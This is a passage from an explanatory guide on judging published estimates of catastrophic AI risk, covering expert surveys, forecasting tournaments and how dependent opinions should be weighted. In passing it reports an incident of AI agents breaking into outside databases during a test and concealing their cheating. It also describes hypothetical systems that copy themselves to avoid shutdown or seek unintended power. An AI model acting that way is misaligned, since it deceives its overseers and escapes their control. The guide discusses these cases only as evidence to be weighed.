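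The Metaculus essay also defends numbers as a way to track changing opinions. Forecasters on the site put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The example makes forecasting look good, but the question had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters had plenty of news to learn from.

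Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. This is sensible, but some measures are justified only if the risk is substantial, and rejecting those measures means assuming that it isn't. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably make existential risk worse. Another reader replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either.

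Critics of outside researchers' estimates haven't explained how anyone could find out that 10% is a better estimate of AI risk than 1%. Nothing published so far justifies that much precision. This objection is weaker against the rougher claim that the risk is too large to ignore, because people can give reasons for or against it.

### Five questions to ask about an argument

The reasoning behind an estimate would matter even if the number were accurate. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but never thought seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Likewise, a government couldn't work out what to guard against from an accurate p(doom) alone.

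The assessor can test an author's reasoning with five questions:

1. Does the author state the premises?
2. Does the author answer the standard rejoinders?
3. Which premise drives the number?
4. What would change the author's mind?
5. Is the evidence current, and does it fit the claim?

An author who states the premises should also say so if no good model connects them to the number. Valentine (2026) observes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most people assume an expert's percentage came from an established procedure, as a rain forecast does. He suggests that before giving a figure, researchers say that there are no good models and that they disagree about basic assumptions. He admits that the caveat usually gets lost when somebody quotes the number.

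The standard rejoinders are the replies that anyone who has read about the subject would expect. For example, an author who writes that people could switch off a dangerous system needs to consider that a capable system might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere, and one who writes that any advanced AI would seek power needs to address the philosophers who dispute this. Gowers sets out arguments and rejoinders in layers, so readers can easily check for the standard ones.

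A reader can find which premise has the largest effect on the estimate by replacing the author's figures, one at a time, with those of a well-informed critic. The author needs the best evidence for that premise.

Asking what would change the author's mind can also expose a contradiction. The Metaculus essay imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But the risk today must be at least the chance of the attack multiplied by the risk after it:

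0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Anyone who would be this alarmed by a fairly plausible event should already be more worried.

Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, as Pinker's guess about simple sums did. Recent evidence can also be about the wrong systems. Breakthrough Journal argues that every high-profile case of AI misbehaviour has involved models in settings designed to test their limits. If so, that is relevant to the products people use today, but it is much weaker evidence about more capable systems that companies haven't built yet.

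### Testing the physicist's argument

Suppose the Nobel-winning physicist, who puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 20%, gives this argument:

> I assume that AI matches the best humans by 2030. Training rewards success, so there is an even chance that some of these systems will seek power their makers never intended. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into outside databases during a test and covered up their cheating. I therefore give our safeguards an 80% chance of failing. If they fail, there is an even chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

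The physicist states most of the premises, which is more than many authors do, but leaves out the premise that people won't learn enough from smaller failures to prevent a large one. The standard objection is that governments and companies would tighten their rules after the first serious accidents, and the physicist doesn't answer it.

The evidence is recent but doesn't fit the claim well. According to Breakthrough Journal, OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards used in its commercial products and had poorly secured the test environment. The physicist's estimate assumes that safeguards are in place. The incident is some evidence that AI agents will break rules to complete a task, but weak evidence that working safeguards would fail 80% of the time.

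When the assessor asks what would lower the estimate, the physicist says that three years without a break-out from properly secured systems would halve the 80%. The overall estimate would then be 10%. The physicist thinks there is a 20% chance of such a clean record. In that case, a break-out should raise the estimate to 22.5%, because the two possibilities have to average out to today's figure:

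0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 22.5% = 20%

So the physicist does have a view that events could change, though a break-out would change it only slightly.

The assessor then finds a well-informed critic and substitutes the critic's figures one at a time:

| Premise | Physicist | Critic | Estimate with only this figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some systems seek power their makers didn't intend | 50% | 40% | 16% |
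| The safeguards fail | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies as a result | 50% | 5% | 2% |

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, for which the physicist offers no evidence. A nuclear war could kill that many people, so there is at least one way it could happen, but the physicist still needs to explain why failed safeguards would lead to something that deadly half the time. Without that explanation, the 20% depends mainly on a guess.

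## Comparing the estimate with those of AI researchers and forecasters

When an estimate depends mainly on a guess, as the physicist's 20% does, it helps to compare it with other people's guesses. Researchers have asked AI scientists, professional forecasters and people who work on AI risk full-time similar questions, and the groups' median answers range from 0.38% to 25%. Some of that range is due to how the questions were worded, and a lot is due to who took part.

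### The survey of AI authors

The largest of these surveys, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), took place in October 2023. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Nearly all estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, picked at random.

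| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, turns out extremely bad in the long run (for example, human extinction) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

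The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Neither 5% nor 16% shows how much the researchers disagree, since the middle half of the answers to the first question covered 19 percentage points.

The second row is odd because the people who got the narrower question gave higher answers, both in 2023 and in the previous survey in 2022. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction in that way can't be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster feel more likely. The difference between 5% and 10% in this survey therefore means very little.

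The same researchers gave even less consistent answers about dates. Their combined forecast put the chance that machines could do every task by 2047 at 50%, but those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. An outside researcher who expects AI to do a lot of good may therefore agree with the median AI researcher about the danger.

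Newer answers would be useful because much has happened in AI since 2023. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 and said the results were coming soon. But the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) still covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It also lists some smaller surveys. In one from 2019, the median estimate among 524 AI researchers was a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In another from 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

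### Criticisms of the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen.

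Dietterich is right that the assumption could matter, but in the table it applies only to the last row, which has the lowest mean and the fewest answers of 10% or more. For that question, respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the mean. The alarming headlines would have been much the same without the assumption. His doubt that most respondents did a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, because the typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey.

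The survey's 15% response rate is a more basic worry, because the results would exaggerate the field's concern if alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by offering everyone $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least concerned, the medians would still be 5%.

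That calculation covers only people who started the survey, and most of those invited didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and women were 66% as likely. These comparisons are reassuring about the kinds of people who took part, but they don't measure the views of those who didn't respond.

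It wouldn't take much bias to move the median. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of the whole population:

(57.8 / 1.4) / (57.8 / 1.4 + 42.2) ≈ 49.5%

The true median would then be below 5%, but there is some evidence against such a bias. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of power. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI.

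Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the survey invitation, and they did respond less often. But in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, almost the same as the 57.8% of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their current field, the share was 48%, so long experience may go with slightly less concern.

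The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, which is mainly what Grace wanted to find out, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is 5%.

### Forecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison between specialists and good forecasters. Everyone answered the same questions in the same period, after receiving background material and debating with one another. Grace and colleagues give these figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

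| Group | Number | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | about 30 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | about 30 | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

(Accounts of the tournament give slightly different group sizes, probably because some participants skipped questions.) The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but there were so few AI experts that the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

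The third row is especially relevant to outside researchers because it shows that specialists in nuclear weapons and biology gave almost the same median as the AI experts. They had all agreed to spend months thinking about catastrophes, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues. Still, the big gap in the tournament was between superforecasters and specialists of every kind, including the AI experts.

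The gap was also larger, in relative terms, for the nearer date. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37.

Estimates varied far more within each group than the medians differed between groups. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was roughly 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

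These estimates are from before ChatGPT. For more recent figures on global catastrophe, the assessor should use the medians from LEAP's Wave 9.

### People who work on the risk full-time

The highest median comes from people whose job is to reduce existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5% or above 95%.

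The question didn't mention AI, so the answers include risks from nuclear war and pandemics. Attendees also understood disempowerment differently. One put the risk of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't consider humans disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

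Few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible, so this group's median is likely to be high whether the danger is large or small. The same selection happens on a smaller scale when people choose to attend a talk. The Harvard audience's median before the event was 50%, on a question adapted from the AI authors survey, where the median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, though the wording and the date also differed.

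The safety leaders have probably read more about the subject than any other group here, and some of them may be worried because of what they read. But their median can't show how much of their worry comes from the evidence and how much they had before they read it.

There is no comparable survey of prominent sceptics. Many of them refuse on principle to give a number, so lists of famous people's estimates tend to over-represent people who are worried about AI.

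### Whether an author's field predicts the estimate

Forecasts by LEAP's experts rarely differed significantly between professional groups, which doesn't support the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and employees of AI companies are excited about it. The panel's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. In the first three surveys, which were mostly about AI progress and adoption, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of groups on each question where one answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

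With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 statistically significant differences. The extra 12 are hard to interpret because the same people answered many questions, so a few unusual respondents could affect several comparisons. Small differences between fields could also have been missed. With about 70 people in each group, a gap of a third of a standard deviation would be statistically significant only about half the time. But any large, consistent difference between the fields should have been obvious.

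In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. Forecasts varied far more within groups than between them.

This has a simple consequence for how much an author's field should count. If economists and computer scientists give nearly the same spread of answers to a question, their average errors must also be nearly the same, whatever the truth turns out to be. An assessor therefore has no reason to trust one field's forecasts more than the other's on that question. The field also says little about what number to expect. If differences between fields accounted for 5% of the variance in people's estimates, learning someone's field would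 shrink the typical error in guessing their estimate by only

1 − √0.95 ≈ 2.5%

These results are about AI progress and economics, and there is less evidence of this kind on extinction. AI researchers in industry and academia both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction. Where they studied seems to have mattered more than whether they worked in industry, since those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median of 10%.

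LEAP's economists had also agreed to make monthly forecasts about AI, so they may have much more in common with the panel's computer scientists than a historian who wrote a first article on AI last week does. An assessor therefore shouldn't discount an estimate just because its author is an economist or a physicist, but should find out what the author has read and which premises they know about.

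### Worried experts and sceptics who worked together

Surveys can show that people disagree without explaining why. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to pin down their disagreement. Eleven were domain experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

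The sceptical and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these tasks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

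Hardly anyone was persuaded. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's drop wasn't mainly due to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

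The participants also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted questions that would be settled by 2030, so that the answers could bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

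Such figures tend to be small for a mathematical reason. Suppose two opponents agree that a finding is 30% likely. Each person's estimates with and without the finding, weighted by those odds, must average to that person's estimate today. The average gap between the two people therefore can't be smaller than today's gap, however strongly each would react. People can expect the answer to a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about what the answer will be, and the two groups didn't disagree enough about what would happen by 2030.

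A question can still be useful to one person without reducing the disagreement much. The institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic would raise the estimate to about 3.4% if the event happened and lower it to about 0.4% if it didn't. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly as useful to them as this one would be to the sceptic. The institute equates that to 5–10% of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

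The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI systems that had tried to gain power, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, which people often argue about, wasn't an important crux for either group.

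Despite their different headline numbers, the groups agreed about a lot. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

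Some of the remaining disagreement was about general views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't take its percentages as typical. The concerned group also differed from the superforecasters in profession, social circle and probably personality, so we can't tell from the project which of these matters most. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could be because peers who changed their minds would have learned something new, or because people tend to believe what their friends believe.

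Two careful people can agree about the next few years of AI and still differ more than a hundredfold about the risk, which is the most useful finding for an assessor. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in economics. The experts disagreed about growth and jobs in 2050 mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

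### Whether sceptics simply don't know the arguments

Each side in this debate tends to think the other is uninformed. In the AI authors survey, 55% of the 671 researchers asked said that people's worries about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that many AI experts are unconcerned because they haven't learned the basic ideas of AI safety.

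Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics who had published at a leading AI conference. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a badly behaved system, and that fears of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Many respondents held a mixture of these views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were overstated.

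The respondents also rated their familiarity with several ideas, including instrumental convergence (the idea that power is useful for almost any goal). Field reports in the summary that only 21% had heard of it. That figure seems to be wrong, because in the detailed results 63% had either never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, so at least 37% must have known something about it. Either way, many AI experts knew little about a central argument for AI risk, and the least concerned respondents tended to know the least.

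That correlation has at least two possible explanations. People who don't know the arguments may be unconcerned because they have never had a reason to worry. Or people who are already worried may read the literature, while those who find the idea silly don't bother. Better education would resolve the disagreement in the first case, but not in the second.

Field's recruitment method could also have produced some of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship on AI risk, where they would have learned the vocabulary alongside people who shared their concern. For example, a survey might include 100 ordinary AI experts, of whom 20% know the term and 40% are worried, with no connection between the two. If it added ten safety researchers who all know the term and are all worried, 60% of the people who know the term would be worried (18 of 30), compared with 40% of those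 who don't (32 of 80), even though reading about the idea had changed nobody's mind.

The AI authors survey counts against a strong version of Field's explanation. If ignorance of the arguments made people unconcerned, researchers who had barely thought about the subject should have given very low numbers, but their median was 5%. Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. That difference could mean that thinking about AI risk makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more, and Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which. (A table in their preprint shows a much larger difference in answers about extremely bad outcomes, but it contradicts the medians elsewhere in the same preprint.)

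The adversarial collaboration fits Field's explanation even less well. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their median estimate barely changed. Unfamiliarity can't explain why these sceptics were unconcerned. It may still explain the views of an engineer who has never heard the arguments, or of a physicist who dismisses them in an interview. An assessor can look for unfamiliarity by checking whether the author answers the standard rejoinders. A low estimate deserves less weight if it comes from someone who can't describe the other side's case, as does a high estimate from someone who knows the safety literature but has never read a serious critic.

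### Placing an outsider's number

To compare an estimate with these surveys, the assessor needs to find the question closest to the author's claim and see where the number falls among the answers. These questions don't assume rapid AI progress, so the assessor should use the physicist's unconditional estimate of 7.4%.

| Group | Closest question | Median | Where 7.4% falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2050 | 2% | 3.7 times the median |
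| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or a similar loss of power from AI within 100 years | 5% | Between the 50th and 59th percentiles |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Above the median, within the middle half |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | In the top quarter |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | In the bottom quarter |

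The physicist's estimate is ordinary among AI authors, high among superforecasters and low among safety leaders. A critic who calls the physicist alarmist or complacent should say compared with whom. Only the first row covers the same event and date as the physicist's estimate. That event, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, is easier to bring about than extinction, but the physicist's deadline is earlier, and the estimate leaves out a loss of power in which few people die.

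It makes more sense to compare small probabilities by ratio than by difference. Both 0.01% and 6% are about three percentage points from the AI experts' median of 3%, but the first is 1/300 of the median and the second is twice the median. In the tournament, the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates was 48 times the 25th, so an estimate 3.7 times the median wouldn't be remarkable.

The economist who knew one premise and guessed the other five estimated about 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' median. That match is no evidence that the five guesses were good, because bad guesses can produce the same number.

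### Why an unusual number is weak evidence of a mistake

In many fields, getting an answer far from everyone else's is a strong sign of error. If fifty engineers calculate the load a bridge can carry and one gets an answer ten times higher than the rest, that engineer has probably made a mistake. We can infer this because the others' methods have a good record and their answers agree closely.

The likelihood ratio shows how much those conditions matter. By definition, half of all estimates fall outside the middle half. Suppose half the people in a group reason well and the other half badly. In a field like bridge engineering, perhaps only 10% of the good reasoners fall outside the middle half, compared with 90% of the bad ones. A bad reasoner would then be nine times as likely as a good one to give an answer outside it, and such an answer would raise the chance that the person reasoned badly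 from 50% to 90%.

With AI risk, good reasoners may fall outside the middle half of estimates almost as often as bad ones. If 45% of good reasoners and 55% of bad ones did, an estimate outside that range would raise the chance of bad reasoning only from 50% to 55%. These numbers are invented, but several findings suggest that the real figures are also close together. Careful people who have heard each other's arguments still give estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relationship with estimates of long-run risk. Most forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the middle of the distribution has been wrong before on a related question.

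An estimate very close to 0% or 100% needs more explanation than one that merely differs from other people's. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, or at 99.99%, claims to have ruled out almost every way of being wrong, and nobody has evidence that good about AI. Such an estimate would be just as overconfident if everyone else agreed with it.

An unusual estimate is most useful as a clue about which assumptions to check. The physicist's 20% and the LEAP experts' 5% both assume rapid progress, so different expectations about how fast AI will improve can't explain the gap. The physicist must expect worse outcomes from such systems than most of the panel does, and the gap most likely comes from the unsupported premise about how many people would die.

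## Checking independence and deciding how much weight to give

A reader who has assessed the physicist's 20% estimate may then find nine other prominent physicists who give similar numbers. How much their agreement should change the reader's view depends on how they reached those numbers. If all ten based their estimates on the same book, together they count for little more than one opinion.

### When agreement is new evidence

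Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Bayes' rule explains why. If *X* and *Y* both believe a claim *H*, the likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is the ratio for *X*'s opinion alone multiplied by

*P*(*Y* agrees with *X* | *H* is true) / *P*(*Y* agrees with *X* | *H* is false)

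A blind follower agrees with *X* whether *X* is right or wrong, so this second ratio is 1. It is also 1 for someone who follows *X* only 40% of the time, if they are equally likely to follow in both cases. *Y*'s agreement adds evidence only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, uses the example of Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Suppose that Beth gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and that someone with no idea of the answer sees that she and Chad agree:

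| How Chad got his answer | Ratio his agreement adds | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| He copied it blindly | 1 | 80% |
| He copied it after a check that catches half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a right answer | 2 | 89% |
| He worked alone and is as good as Beth | 4 | 94% |

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that sensible people don't copy blindly. They check the answer, or at least the source's reliability, so even a borrowed opinion usually adds something. Barnett accepts this but thinks it supports his own account, in which an opinion counts to the extent that it couldn't have been predicted from the opinions already known. If Chad might have found a mistake in Beth's answer, his agreement wasn't certain in advance, so it counts for something. If we already know that he vetted Beth and decided to copy her, the vetting is evidence, but his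 answer adds nothing further.

People's judgments can also be dependent when nobody has copied anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, all using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. If they all say a chicken is male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, the same as if only one of them had looked. Estimates from researchers who have never met may be dependent in the same way if they all rest on the same analogy, such as the fate of large animals after humans arrived, or the many technologies that people once feared for no good reason.

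In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and defends, with qualifications, siding with the larger number of experts. He agrees that the principle points to something important, which economists study as information cascades. In a cascade, people who decide one after another copy those before them and ignore their own evidence. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no link between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman thinks this is a bad default because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. That seems right for AI risk, where a few books and reports have shaped most of the debate.

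Goldman thinks counting the experts on each side may still be reasonable when nearly all of them agree. When they are more evenly split, as they are about AI, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

### How many opinions ten opinions are worth

A group of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose *n* people make errors of the same typical size, with variance *σ*², and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The error of their average has variance

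*σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent opinions would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten opinions correlated at 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent opinions. The table shows how little each additional person adds.

| Correlation | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
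|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other researchers found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The formula needs the correlation between errors, but these figures are for the forecasts themselves. They can exaggerate the problem, because good forecasters also agree when they are right.

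Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured that correlation at about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth in a survey of American economic forecasters that began in 1968. Averaging a large group therefore cut the mean squared error by only about 40% for inflation and 20% for growth, and five to ten forecasters gave most of the benefit. They also proved that, for groups picked at random, the formula works with the average correlation even if some pairs are more correlated than others (strictly, it uses the average covariance divided by the average variance).

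Nobody can measure how correlated the errors in estimates of AI catastrophe are, because nobody knows how far off any estimate is. A guess of 0.6 seems reasonable for ten outsiders who learned about the risk from the same few authors. That would be too high for a group that included a security specialist, a historian of arms control and an engineer who each worked from their own material.

Readers who have no idea how their sources are correlated could use a more drastic rule. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) look for the strategy that does best under the worst possible correlation. If there are two states of the world and two actions, one such strategy uses a single source and ignores the rest. Most readers needn't be that cautious, but the result is a good argument for studying one excellent source before counting how many sources agree.

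### Tracing where a number came from

To estimate how much an outsider's opinion adds, the assessor needs to know what the outsider read, who they work with, and when they settled on a number.

The easiest way to start checking independence is to look at the references. If a historian's essay on AI cites Carlsmith's report and little else, the historian's estimate is partly Carlsmith's. The estimate still adds some evidence if the historian tested Carlsmith's argument. Goldman gives the example of a person who listens to someone else's reasons, thinks of objections the other person never considered, and answers them. An essay that raises new objections, rather than only restating the argument, is evidence of this kind of testing.

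Co-authors, colleagues and funders matter because people discuss their views long before they publish them. Gowers advises Tsimerman's institute, so the two mathematicians' concern probably counts as fewer than two independent opinions. According to the blog post *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, averaging friends' guesses may help less than averaging strangers' guesses because friends tend to have the same information.

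It also helps to guess the author's estimate from what they have read and the people they know before looking at it. If the guess is right, the estimate adds little. A surprising estimate is more informative, but only if there is a reason behind it. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless the die lands on six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but his answer adds no information about logic to Beth's.

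The date the author settled on the number shows whose opinions could have influenced it. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, cites research in which one articulate and assertive participant could sway a whole group towards their preference. People can avoid this by writing down their estimates privately before a discussion, as Kahneman's textbook team did. An old email or set of lecture notes with the number in it can be much better evidence than an author's memory of having "always thought about 20%".

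### Who gets heard

Even if every author worked alone, the ones a reader hears about wouldn't be typical of their fields. Suppose 100 of 1,000 physicists put the risk from AI above 10%. If a fifth of those 100 speak about it publicly, and only 1% of the other 900 do, the public will hear from 20 worried physicists and nine others. About 69% of the speakers will be worried, compared with 10% of the field. In a field where sceptics enjoy arguing with alarmists, sceptics could be overrepresented instead.

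A reader can't infer what physicists think from the physicists in the news. In a field of thousands, some prizewinner was almost bound to estimate the risk at 20%, and journalists unsurprisingly found that person. This doesn't weaken the physicist's argument, which the reader can judge separately.

Audiences select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, ten times that of the surveyed AI authors, partly because of who chose to come.

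Besides the differences in wording and date, the Harvard audience had to choose from broad ranges such as 40–60%, while the AI authors could give any number. Several surveys allow a better comparison because they asked, in the same words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The dates and the people still differ, but the wording can't explain the gap.

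The event also made the audience's opinions less independent. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher estimate and six gave a lower one. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The people least familiar with the subject gained the most confidence. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to establish anything. An outsider who has just heard one persuasive speaker may therefore hold an opinion that comes partly from that speaker, and feel surer of it than before.

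The study lists as limitations that attendees may have felt pressure to give high answers after the talk, that half the audience is missing from the matched results, and that one event with one speaker may not be typical. Its two authors are Soares and the event's moderator.

### Interests on every side

When only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, Goldman advises trusting the other, unless there are better grounds for choosing. Guerrero (2016) asks what to do if all the experts may be biased, or if nobody knows which of them are. He suspects that this is the usual situation, and it is certainly the situation with AI risk.

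| Who | What they may gain or lose | Which way it could push an estimate |
|---|---|---|
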